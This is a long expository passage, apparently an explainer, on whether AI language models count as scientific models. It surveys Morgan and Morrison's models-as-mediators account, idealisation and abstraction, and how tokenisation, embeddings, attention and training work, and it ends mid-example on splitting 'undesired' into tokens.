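# Language models as scientific models: abstraction, idealisation and the representation of meaning

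## What is a scientific model, and how does a language model work?

A scientific model is an object, equation or computer program that researchers study in place of something else to learn about it. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn about a real car's air resistance, and climate scientists run programs to learn about the atmosphere. A language model is a trained neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text or to a missing one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether a language model is also a scientific model, that is, whether researchers can study it in place of a language or a speaker and learn about either.

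### Scientific models

A model stands in for something else, which philosophers call its target, and they call the model itself the vehicle. Researchers first learn how the vehicle behaves and then work out what this tells them about the target, which can be the harder step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model ship at one hundredth of full size. Engineers can measure the water resistance on the small hull, but they cannot multiply the result by a hundred to get the resistance on the real ship, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear and has to be worked out separately.

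Models also differ from theories and from data. Ladyman and Nefdt illustrate this with the planet Mercury in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are a theory, and they contain nothing specific to Mercury. To apply them, an astronomer needs a model, which consists of two point masses, one for the planet and one for the Sun, with starting positions and momenta. The data are the recorded positions of Mercury in the sky. Astronomers rarely compare the theory with raw data. They first discard faulty readings and fit a smooth curve through the rest, and philosophers call the result a model of data. Newton's model leaves out Mercury's magnetic field (an abstraction) and treats the planet as a point (an idealisation). Nineteenth-century astronomers discovered that it also gets the orbit slightly wrong, but it remains a very good model for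 most purposes.

Some models have no theory of their subject behind them. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down a pair of equations for a population of prey, x, and a population of predators, y:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply without predators, and m is the rate at which predators die without prey. The product xy represents encounters between the two, while a and b set how much these encounters reduce the prey and increase the predators. The populations rise and fall in cycles around averages of x = m/b and y = r/a. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, both averages are 50. If fishing removes both species at a rate of 0.1, r falls to 0.9 and m rises to 0.6, so the prey average rises to 60 and the predator average falls to 45. Few people would guess without a model that indiscriminate fishing can favour the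 prey. Only observation can show whether real fish behave this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Lotka and Volterra wrote the equations without a theory of predation, using only common-sense assumptions and the mathematics of differential equations.

In 1963 the philosopher Mary Hesse gave an influential account, based on analogy, of what entitles us to reason from vehicle to target. When billiard balls serve as a model of the molecules in a gas, the properties that the two share, such as mass, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the colours that billiard balls have and molecules lack, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers properties that nobody has yet sorted into shared or unshared. For instance, scientists might not yet know whether molecules scatter off one another with the same cross section as billiard balls. Hesse valued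 the neutral analogy most for research because it is a source of new hypotheses to test. She also allowed for purely formal analogies, in which the same equation describes objects with little else in common, such as a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit.

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers considered models less important than theories. On the syntactic view, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal system, and a model is a second, more familiar interpretation of those sentences. Billiard balls are a model of the kinetic theory of gases because the theory's equations come out true when read as equations about billiard balls. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel thought such models were useful for teaching but otherwise dispensable. The later semantic view treats a theory as a family of models rather than a set of sentences. It borrows its notion of a model from logic,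 where a model is a structure that makes the sentences of a theory true. In this sense, two perfect spheres attracting each other in empty space are a model of Newtonian mechanics. They also represent the Sun and a planet, but a structure can make a theory true without representing part of the world, and vice versa. Both views tie models closely to theories, so neither fits Lotka and Volterra's equations well. In 1999, Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison departed from both views, arguing that models are partly independent of both theory and data.

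### Language models

In *Speech and Language Processing*, a leading textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. All the parts of the model serve to compute a list of probabilities for the next word. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

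The units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), though a linguist would not divide the word that way. English words are mostly kept whole because English dominates the training text, but words in other languages are split more often. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the twelve German words in the title of a paper by Einstein become 27 tokens.

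A neural network calculates with numbers, so a language model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The usual explanation for how these numbers can relate to a word's meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed it in 1954, and J. R. Firth summed it up three years later: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." For example, someone who has never met the word "difficult" but reads of difficult decisions and of hills that are difficult to climb can work out that it means something close to "hard".

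A toy example shows how to turn a word's neighbours into numbers. If "cat" occurs four times near "fed" and once near "paid" in a small collection of texts, its vector is (4, 1). In the same collection, "dog" might have the vector (3, 2) and "invoice" (0, 5). The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths.

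cos(cat, dog) = (4×3 + 1×2) / (√17 × √13) = 14 / 14.87 ≈ 0.94

cos(cat, invoice) = (4×0 + 1×5) / (√17 × √25) = 5 / 20.62 ≈ 0.24

The vector for "cat" is close to the vector for "dog" and far from the one for "invoice". "Dog" and "invoice" score 0.55, which seems rather high and shows how poorly two context words separate meanings. Practical systems use far more. Since the 2000s researchers have mostly let a network learn the vectors instead of counting. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, trains a small network to predict a word's neighbours. Its vectors support a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

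How much this establishes about meaning depends on how one reads the hypothesis. As Ladyman and Nefdt note, some treat the company a word keeps as a proxy for its meaning, while others hold that it constitutes the meaning. The cosine scores support the first reading, but they don't show whether the second is true, because they would be the same if the company were only a good proxy.

Word2Vec gives each word a single fixed vector, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share the same list of numbers. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, avoids this problem with a mechanism called attention, which revises each token's vector using the tokens around it. For every token, the network computes three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three tables of learned numbers. To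 update "it" in "The student chose the class because it", the network multiplies the query of "it", entry by entry, with the key of each token so far and adds the products, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If "class" scores 2 and "student" scores 0, and we ignore the other tokens, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network adds up the values of the tokens in those proportions and uses the sum to revise the vector for "it", which now carries a good deal of information from "class".

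A transformer repeats this operation many times. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, for a total of 9,216, and each head can specialise during training in a different relation between words. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers add a numerical code for each position. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into the list of probabilities. To write text, a program draws a token from the list, appends it to the input, and runs the whole network again.

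### Training

The numbers in all those tables are the network's parameters, or weights, and no engineer chooses them by hand. They start out more or less random. Training then adjusts them to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | tokens 1 to i−1)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Confident correct predictions add almost nothing to the loss, and confident wrong ones add a lot. In the example above, if the text continues with "all", the loss for that token is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. If it had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. If the next token after "all" is "the", and the model gives it a probability of 0.77, the loss for that token is 0.26 and the average over the two tokens is 0.54.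 An algorithm called gradient descent calculates, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and makes the change. It then repeats the process on more text.

This first stage is called pretraining. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody needs to label it and developers can use enormous quantities. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and hears the right answer after each mistake.

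Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is a poor assistant. Given the instruction to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers therefore fine-tune the base model, training it further on narrower material. They first train it on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on preferences. People, or other language models, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. The chosen response can still be bad. In one pair from a well-known preference dataset, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the chosen answer is false.

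A later addition to training is reinforcement learning on outcomes that a computer can check. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, and the training procedure rewards attempts that end in the right answer, without using human text as the standard of correctness. The model still outputs a list of probabilities over tokens, but the procedure no longer trains it to match the frequencies of tokens in human writing.

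The systems of 2026 are even further from simple word predictors. Many accept images, typically using an additional trained component that converts a picture into the kind of vectors the network already handles. They also use tools. In the simplest case, the model generates a line of text that calls a search engine or a calculator, and a program carries out the call and adds the result to the input as more text. This cycle can repeat for a long time. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had worked largely autonomously for over a week on genomics research, assembling data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and training a machine-learning model of its own. Training data has also changed. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lists public and private datasets and synthetic data alongside text from the open internet.

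Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the loss function that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot do anything more interesting. People who reason this way overlook the later stages of training and treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The criticism seems right, but it is not evidence that a given model has richer abilities. To find that out, researchers have to examine the trained network.

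### Two meanings of "model"

The term "language model" comes from engineering. Fred Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM coined it between 1975 and 1985, while building machines to recognise speech. For them, and for most people who train such systems now, a model is a probability distribution fitted to data, and a better model gives a higher probability to text outside that data. A system can do well by that standard even if no one uses it to learn about language.

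Ladyman and Nefdt ask whether language models have the features that make other things scientific models. They are not concerned with the word "model" itself, which has several meanings inside science as well as outside it. Millière and Buckner similarly say that everyone agrees these systems learn the statistics of their training text, and that the dispute is over whether they are models of language in some deeper sense. Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, doubts that one system can work well both as a product and as a tool for studying language. A developer who wants a safe and useful product filters and curates the training text, while a linguist who wants to study a language needs that text to be as close as possible to the way people really use it.

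So the scientific claim needs its own argument, which must name a target and give some reason to think that findings about the network also apply to that target. Lotka and Volterra could easily name their target by saying that x in their equations stands for the prey, but nobody has said what any one of Llama's 405 billion parameters stands for.

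## What did Morgan and Morrison mean by calling models mediators?

Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, and Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of physics, set out their account in "Models as mediating instruments", a chapter of their 1999 edited volume *Models as Mediators*. They drew on the other contributors' case studies from physics, chemistry and economics to describe how scientists use models. They concluded that a model can serve as an instrument for investigating a theory, the world or both, and that it can do this because it depends only partly on each.

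Morgan and Morrison compare models to tools. A hammer is separate from the nail and the wall, but it connects the two. People learn little about walls from a hammer, whereas a cook who puts a thermometer into boiling jam learns how hot the jam is. Morgan and Morrison think scientific models are like thermometers in this respect. To show why, they look at how scientists construct models, how models function, what they represent, and how people learn from them.

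### Construction

Morgan and Morrison found that researchers seldom derived the models in their case studies from theory alone or from data alone. This suggests that most of these models were not simply applications of a theory or summaries of data.

Much of their evidence is from economics. In *Built-in justification*, another chapter of the volume, Boumans (1999) studied mathematical models of the business cycle, the alternation of boom and recession. He found that economists built these models from theoretical ideas, views about policy, mathematical techniques, data and metaphors, and he compared the work to baking a cake without a recipe. For example, in 1933 Ragnar Frisch started from the metaphor of a wooden rocking horse. If you keep hitting the horse with a stick, it rocks in its own rhythm, however irregular the blows. Frisch thought that an economy might likewise turn irregular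 shocks into fairly regular cycles. He took equations from the mathematics of damped oscillations, combined them with a theory of investment, and chose plausible values for the constants. The model produced a main cycle of about eight and a half years, close to what economists believed they saw in the records. Frisch could not have derived this model from the theory of investment or from the records.

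Boumans also concluded that some of the testing happens during construction. Economists wanted a model that produced cycles, satisfied certain theoretical and statistical requirements and was useful for policy, and they kept adjusting the ingredients until they had one. His later paper with Herfeld, *Progress in Economics*, qualifies the idea that model building has no recipe. It describes how economists turned successful models into "common recipes" and templates, which they applied to new problems. An economist who starts from a template improvises less than Frisch did, but still doesn't derive the model from a theory of the new subject.

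Physicists work in a similar way. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the forces between quarks, is too hard to apply directly to an atomic nucleus, so physicists have used simpler models, such as one in which quarks move freely inside a small bag they cannot leave. Stephan Hartmann's chapter in the volume argues that a story of this kind is part of the model, because it makes a connection with the underlying theory plausible when nobody can derive the model from the theory. Climate models combine several theories, including fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and electromagnetism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. None of these would produce a climate model by itself.

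Morgan and Morrison call the result partial independence, and they consider it an advantage. If researchers used a theory to correct every reading in an experiment, agreement between the readings and the theory would be poor evidence for the theory. Similarly, a model that only restated a theory could not help anyone find out how well the theory describes the world, and neither could a model with no connection to the theory or the world. Morgan and Morrison compare this to correlation. Temperatures in Celsius correlate perfectly with the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, so someone who has the first list learns nothing from the second. If two lists have a correlation of zero, one is no guide to the other. A correlation between these extremes shows how closely the two are associated and gives researchers a reason to look further. The comparison is loose, because a perfect correlation between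 two quantities that nobody had thought to connect would be a major discovery, and because Morgan and Morrison don't offer a scale for measuring a model's independence.

Morrison's own chapter, *Models as autonomous agents*, contains the best-known example. Nineteenth-century physicists had two ways to treat a moving fluid. They could ignore its viscosity, or internal friction, which gave them equations they could solve but also the false result that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance. Or they could use the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity but which nobody could solve for most practical cases. In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl found a method that avoided both problems. He had watched water flow past obstacles in a small tunnel he built, and saw that friction mattered only in a thin layer next to the solid surface. In water flowing past a flat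 plate at one metre per second, this boundary layer is about 1.6 millimetres thick ten centimetres from the plate's front edge. Prandtl therefore used simplified equations with viscosity for the layer and the equations of a frictionless fluid for the rest, and he could solve both. Morrison emphasises that he got this division from looking at the water, and that existing theory did not specify how to make it.

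Defenders of the semantic view, which treats a theory as a family of models, were not persuaded. Da Costa and French (2000), in *Models, Theories, and Structures*, reply that no sensible person thinks scientists deduce all their models from theory. On their version of the semantic view, it makes no difference where a model comes from. Once Prandtl had his model, a philosopher could describe it as a mathematical structure and examine how that structure relates to those of the classical theory. They also point out that Prandtl's solutions still had to satisfy constraints from the classical equations.

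Da Costa and French use partial structures to describe unfinished or inexact models. An ordinary relation between two things either holds or does not hold. A partial relation sorts pairs of things into three sets, according to whether the relation holds, fails or is still undecided for them. These sets correspond to Hesse's positive, negative and neutral analogies. For instance, physicists sometimes model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The analogy holds for the way nuclear forces saturate, but it fails in that the inside of a nucleus is not a classical liquid. Any respects in which physicists do not yet know whether the analogy holds belong in the third set.

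They add that autonomy is often temporary. In 1935 the brothers Fritz and Heinz London published a model of superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Fritz London had always expected that a quantum theory would account for it, and physicists developed one about twenty years later. Similarly, mathematicians later worked out how to derive Prandtl's boundary layer from the Navier–Stokes equations as a limiting case for very small viscosity.

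Morgan and Morrison can accept nearly all of this, because their claim is about how scientists build models and what they can do with them. Da Costa and French agree that a model may come from experiment and then become a focus of research in its own right. Two decades is also a long time to use a model without a theory behind it. The remaining disagreement is about how much a structural description explains. Set theory can describe anything that has parts and relations, so its ability to describe Prandtl's finished model is little evidence of how much theory contributed to it. French's later *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms* (2021) presents the semantic approach as a device that philosophers may use to represent certain features of scientific practice. On that reading, the approach hardly conflicts with Morgan and Morrison's view.

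Brading (2011), in *Structuralist Approaches to Physics*, tries to combine the two positions. She starts from a hierarchy that Patrick Suppes proposed in 1962, with models of a high-level theory at the top and models of data at the bottom. Suppes required every level to have a theory that its models make true, and neighbouring levels to be isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one mapping between them preserves all the relevant relations. Brading requires only that neighbouring levels share some structure, and she gives mediating models their own level with a blank space where the theory would be. Morgan and Morrison had denied that models sit in the middle of any such hierarchy, because so many of the models' ingredients come from outside it. Brading's version still leaves room for partial independence. However, almost any two models share some structure, so the interesting question is how much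 and what kind, which she leaves to the study of individual cases.

### Function

When Morgan and Morrison say that models function autonomously, they mean that scientists can use them as tools for a range of tasks, such as exploring a theory, designing a lens or planning an economic policy. Their use in measurement has caused the most argument.

Their example is a pendulum. Physicists can use one to measure g, the acceleration due to gravity, which is about 9.81 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. In the simplest model, a point mass swings through a very small angle on a weightless string, without friction. If the string has length l and a full swing back and forth takes time T, Newton's laws give

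g = 4π²l / T²

A real pendulum differs from this model in several ways, and each of them affects the result. Suppose that g is exactly 9.81, the string is 1 metre long, and the bob swings out to 10 degrees on either side. Wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones. The period increases by a factor of roughly 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the angle in radians. Ten degrees is 0.1745 radians, so the factor is 1.0019, and the period is 2.0099 seconds where the simple model gives 2.0061. A physicist who times the swing perfectly but ignores the correction gets

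g = 4π² × 1 / 2.0099² ≈ 9.77

This is too low by about 0.4 per cent, and a better stopwatch would not help. The other corrections are smaller. If the bob is a solid steel ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, its size lowers the result by a further 0.0035 m/s², and the buoyancy of the air lowers it by about 0.0015 m/s². Anyone who wants four reliable figures has to make all these corrections. Nelson and Olsson's *Pendulum* (1986) works through them and describes a simple laboratory experiment that determined g to four significant figures.

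Morgan and Morrison conclude that the apparatus determines how precise the measurement is, while the corrected model determines how accurate it is. Nobody could get a good value of g from the physical pendulum without the model, and in that sense, they say, the model itself functions as a measuring instrument.

Several philosophers have since defended similar claims, and Boge, in *Models* (2025), rejects them. He reconstructs the reasoning in a later paper by Morrison as an argument with two premises: models are indispensable for realistic measurements, and whatever is indispensable for realistic measurements is a measuring instrument. He accepts the first premise and denies the second. If the only technician who can operate a laboratory's equipment is unable to work before her morning coffee, the coffee maker is indispensable for the laboratory's measurements, but it is not a measuring instrument.

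Boge thinks that a measuring instrument has to change because the thing it measures changes. He imagines a physicist who knows in advance what state a system will be in and sets a dial to match. The dial would always be right, but it would be a poor measuring instrument because the system has no influence on it. If a physicist carries the pendulum up a 3,000-metre mountain, where gravity is weaker, each full swing takes about a thousandth of a second longer, but the equation in the physicist's notebook stays the same. On Boge's view, measurement combines physical contact with inference, and models are part of the inference.

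Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, describes a case that is harder for Boge. A thermometer slightly cools a very small cup of tea, so its reading is too low. Suppose a computer simulation corrects the reading and displays the result. Parker argues that the display can count as a measurement outcome, because it is the state of a physical device and part of the measuring process. Michela Massimi and Wahid Bhimji, writing about particle physics, argue that simulations can also be in causal contact with their targets, for example when physicists calibrate them against data. Boge replies that the contact is too indirect. He says the tea may cause an unexpected thermometer reading, but an unexpected simulation result comes from the simulation's assumptions, its code or the hardware.

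This seems right for a simulation that is already running, but less obviously so for a model that researchers keep recalibrating with new data. Morgan and Morrison could give up the literal claim without much loss, since they already say that physicists use the real pendulum to perform the measurement. Boge himself calls models "cognitive instruments", meaning aids to inference and understanding, and such an instrument can still mediate between theory and world. But the comparison with the thermometer becomes weaker, because the jam heats the mercury, whereas nothing in the world need act on a finished model during use. What people learn about the world from such a model must therefore depend on what went into it and how it represents its target.

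### Representation

Morgan and Morrison think that representation separates instruments of investigation from mere tools. A thermometer's mercury column represents the temperature because it rises and falls with it, whereas a hammer represents nothing. They call a model a "rendering" rather than a mirror image. By this they mean a partial representation that leaves out some of the real system, translates it into another form, or captures only a portion of it. Lotka and Volterra, for example, represented the fish in a sea as two numbers that change over time. The numbers don't need to resemble fish, but we can reasonably ask whether they rise and fall as the populations do.

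A model can represent a theory as well as a part of the world. The pendulum model is an instance of the motion that Newton's laws describe, and it also represents an actual bob on a string. These two roles are hard to separate in Prandtl's water tunnel. The tunnel reproduced on a small scale how a fluid flows past a solid body. Prandtl could also see in it where each of the two theoretical treatments applied, because the water outside the boundary layer moved much as the frictionless equations described. This helped him build a mathematical model that connected the theory with real flows.

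R. I. G. Hughes's chapter on the Ising model describes a stranger kind of representation. Physicists introduced this model in the 1920s to study magnets. It consists of a grid of sites, each of which has a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree:

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the spins of two neighbouring sites, the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs, and J is a positive number that sets the strength of the interaction. When the grid is cold, most spins line up and the grid is magnetised. Above a critical temperature, the magnetisation disappears. A real magnet is far more complicated than this. Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation of a three-dimensional Ising model is proportional to the difference from that temperature raised to the power of about 0.33, so when the difference becomes ten times smaller, the magnetisation falls by slightly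 more than half. Experimenters find very nearly the same exponent for the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour near the fluid's critical point, even though a fluid has no grid of spins.

Physicists say that such systems belong to the same universality class, which means that they behave alike near the critical point despite being made of different things. Morgan and Morrison take from Hughes the idea that the Ising model is a representative of this class, in the sense that it stands for the other members because it is one of them. A physicist can study the simplest member and apply some of the results to the others, but only those about behaviour near the critical point. The model can be trusted as a guide to boiling water because of separate theory and experiment about which systems belong to the class, not because it is simple.

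Morgan and Morrison call models instruments, but they reject instrumentalism, the doctrine that theories and models are devices for calculating and predicting and need not describe anything. If models were instruments only in the way that hammers are, scientists could do things with them but would learn nothing about why those things work. An engineer could fit a curve to measurements of drag and get useful predictions for similar shapes. Prandtl's model of the boundary layer also lets the engineer explain the drag as a result of friction, which slows the fluid near the surface and can make the flow break away from it.

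Boge is closer to instrumentalism on this point. He argues that models can give us understanding even when much of what they assume is false, as long as they get the connections between observed things right. Engineers use the ideal gas law successfully, for example, although its picture of a gas is wrong in many respects. Morgan and Morrison can accept the false assumptions, because a rendering may distort. They would still want to know what in the model corresponds to something in the gas. Calling a model a "rendering" doesn't settle this, because the term allows for an imperfect copy without giving a standard for telling a good rendering from a bad one.

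### Learning

According to Morgan and Morrison, people learn from a model by building it and then manipulating it, and learn little by just looking at it. There are no general rules for building a model, so the modeller has to find out which ingredients fit together, and may discover that two plausible assumptions conflict. Those who use the finished model learn by changing something in it and seeing what follows.

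Morgan illustrates this with the American economist Irving Fisher, who in 1911 pictured the money economy as a merchant's balance. Fisher's equation of exchange states that MV = PT, where M is the quantity of money, V is how often each unit changes hands in a year, P is the price level and T is the volume of trade. A purse of weight M hangs on one side of the balance at a distance V from the pivot, and goods of weight T hang on the other side at a distance P. If M is 10, V is 4 and T is 20, the balance is level when P is 2. If M doubles to 20 while V and T stay the same, the goods must be moved out to a distance of 4 to restore the balance. The equation gives the same results, but a real balance also swings before it settles, and nothing in the equation corresponds to this. The swinging helped Fisher to think about the periods of adjustment after a change in the quantity of money, which he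 connected with booms and slumps. The model therefore contained something that the theory lacked, though it took further work to decide whether economies really behave like that.

Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, agrees that people learn from models by building and manipulating them, but thinks Morgan and Morrison left this insight underdeveloped. She argues that besides being independent of theory and data, a model must exist in some material form that people can work on, because nobody can manipulate a pure abstraction. She therefore treats models as "epistemic tools", artefacts that researchers design to make certain questions easier to study. Even marks on paper count as a material form. Ursula Klein, another contributor to the 1999 volume, had studied the chemical formulas that Jacob Berzelius introduced in the early nineteenth century. Chemists could rearrange the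 letters and numbers on paper to try out different accounts of how a compound was put together. They could do this largely because of the notation, since a prose description of the same substances would have been much harder to rearrange.

Knuuttila also disagrees with Morgan and Morrison about why we learn from models. They say it is because models represent, but she doubts that this explains very much on either of two accounts of representation. Some philosophers have identified representation with a shared structure, such as an isomorphism. This is too strict, because scientists often represent things with inaccurate models. Isomorphism is also symmetrical, so a pendulum would have to represent the equation that represents it, which it does not. Other philosophers say that a model represents something because scientists use it to do so. This allows for inaccuracy and gets the direction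 of representation right, but then saying that we learn from a model because it represents amounts to little more than saying that we learn from it because we use it to learn.

She proposes instead that much of the justification comes from what researchers build into a model, including data, theoretical assumptions and established mathematical methods. More comes from comparing the results with observations and with other models. She also thinks that simplifications can be useful in themselves, because they make a problem manageable, and that we need not always treat them as defects to correct.

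Knuuttila does not deny that many models represent real things, so the dispute is about whether representation explains how people learn from them. Morgan and Morrison can fairly reply that their renderings were never supposed to be accurate copies, so her criticism of isomorphism does not apply to them. And while manipulation explains how people learn about the model, they still need a reason to apply the results to something else. To apply Lotka and Volterra's result about fishing to the Adriatic, a biologist has to take x as standing for the prey fish there, and needs some evidence that the equations describe those fish tolerably well. The built-in knowledge and comparisons Knuuttila describes can supply that evidence, but the biologist still has to say what x stands for. Her criticism does count against the idea that representation is a sufficient explanation, because anyone can declare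 that x stands for fish without learning anything about them.

Morgan and Morrison do not define "model" or give criteria for what counts as one. Their volume includes a water tunnel, systems of equations, a merchant's balance and chemical formulas, and a definition broad enough to cover all of these would probably exclude very little. As a result, they cannot settle by definition whether something unfamiliar, such as a language model, counts as a model. Anyone who wants to argue that it does has to examine how engineers made it, which theory or part of the world it represents, and what researchers can learn by manipulating it.

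## What is left out and what is distorted when a language model is built?

Engineers make many decisions before, during and after training a language model. Some leave out features of language, and others give the model features that no language has. Philosophers of science call the first abstraction and the second idealisation, and they apply this distinction to models in general.

### Omission and distortion

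In *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) holds that an abstract description leaves things out but contains nothing false, whereas an idealised description simplifies a thing by treating it as having features it clearly lacks. The philosopher Martin Jones had published nearly the same view in 2005. Every description is abstract to some degree, because nobody can mention everything, but a scientist could in principle avoid idealising altogether.

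Most models both abstract and idealise. The simplest models of natural selection follow the variants of a single gene and ignore the rest, which is an abstraction. They also assume an infinitely large population without mutation, which is an idealisation, because real populations are finite and genes mutate.

As Godfrey-Smith points out, omitting a factor in mathematics usually means imagining it absent. A biologist can describe a population in words without mentioning mutation, but an equation for how gene frequencies change either has a term for mutation or describes a population in which mutation never happens.

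Margaret Morrison later used the two words differently. According to Reutlinger and Hartmann's review of her 2015 book, *Reconstructing Reality*, an idealisation is a simplification that scientists can gradually correct, and an abstraction is a description that nothing physical could satisfy but that the mathematics requires. Her main example is the sharp change at a critical temperature, such as when a magnet loses its magnetisation. Physicists derive it by assuming infinitely many particles. In a finite Ising model, every average is a ratio of finite sums of smooth terms, so it can change steeply with temperature but never has a kink or jump. If physicists replaced infinity with the real number of particles, they would lose the sharp transition they wanted to explain.

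This differs from the ordinary case, in which a ball rolling on smoother and smoother planes gets closer to frictionless motion. Morrison's second example is the Hardy–Weinberg law, which assumes an infinite population. Under this law, if two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, the possible pairs have frequencies p², 2pq and q². This example seems weaker, because biologists can calculate how far a finite population will stray from the law. In a population of N individuals, chance typically changes p by about √(pq/2N) in one generation. If p is 0.5, that is 0.05 for 50 individuals and 0.005 for 5,000.

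Most philosophers would call both infinities idealisations. Whatever the label, Morrison's point is that scientists can reduce some distortions step by step, while a model would stop working without others.

### Why scientists idealise

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion and classifies it by purpose. A Galilean idealisation makes a problem easier to calculate, and scientists expect to remove it when their methods improve. Galileo, for example, studied falling bodies as if the air offered no resistance. A minimalist idealisation helps to explain something by keeping only the factors that make a difference to it. One explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that the molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't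 affect the result, so including them wouldn't improve the explanation. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several incompatible models because no single one serves all their purposes. The US National Weather Service uses three inconsistent models because it gets better forecasts from them than from one.

Rohwer and Rice's *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) argues for a fourth kind of idealisation. In the Hawk–Dove game, a model from evolutionary biology, animals compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight for it and risk losing C through injury, while doves retreat if attacked. If C is larger than V, the population is stable when the proportion of hawks is V/C, so with V = 2 and C = 10 only a fifth of the animals are hawks. Biologists wanted to know whether selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fighting at all, not to describe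 a particular species, so a more realistic population would not have given them a better answer.

These accounts differ over whether scientists should remove a distortion, but they say little about how to do so. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, examine attempts in economics and find that removing an idealisation seldom means just reversing the steps that introduced it. They describe four kinds of work. Recomposing means putting omitted causes back, which is difficult when they interact with those already in the model. Reformulating means changing the mathematical form, and some models stop working without their original form. Concretising means giving an abstract concept definite content. For example, the economist Frank Knight imagined people with perfect knowledge of the present and future, and later remarked that such a person would be a slot machine with no intelligence.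 To correct this, an economist would have to add reasoning as well as limit what people know. Situating means fitting a model to a particular case, as when economists drew different supply-and-demand diagrams for racehorses and for fish.

Knuuttila and Morgan also observe that scientists often start with a simple model rather than simplifying a more complicated one, in which case there is no fuller version to go back to. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, criticises the assumption that philosophers can divide a model into accurate and inaccurate parts and excuse the inaccurate ones as irrelevant. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that the usual account of removing idealisations is too neat. But they think scientists can justify an idealisation without reversing it completely, for example by relating the model to others that are only somewhat more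 realistic.

### The choices in a language model

A model's representational design is the choice of medium, format and parts used to represent its target. Knuuttila and Morgan give the example of game theory, whose founders described the same game with a table of payoffs, a branching tree of decisions or a set of solutions in space. Each form makes some features of the game easier to see than others. A language model's design consists of tokens, vectors, probabilities and the text that developers select for training. What this design omits or distorts depends on the target. Suppose the target is English as a public language, meaning the conventions that a community of speakers and writers shares.

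Tokenisation comes first. Engineers usually run an algorithm that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary gives the network more entries to score at every step, while a smaller one splits texts into more tokens. The engineers choose the method and the size, but frequency then determines the pieces, without regard to grammar.

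Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, mentions that some language models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". A linguist would divide it into the prefix "un-", the stem "desire" and the ending "-ed". To get the probability of the whole word, the model multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, each given the text before it. Suppose that after "The drug had an" these are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9 (the figures are invented):

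p(undesired) = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009

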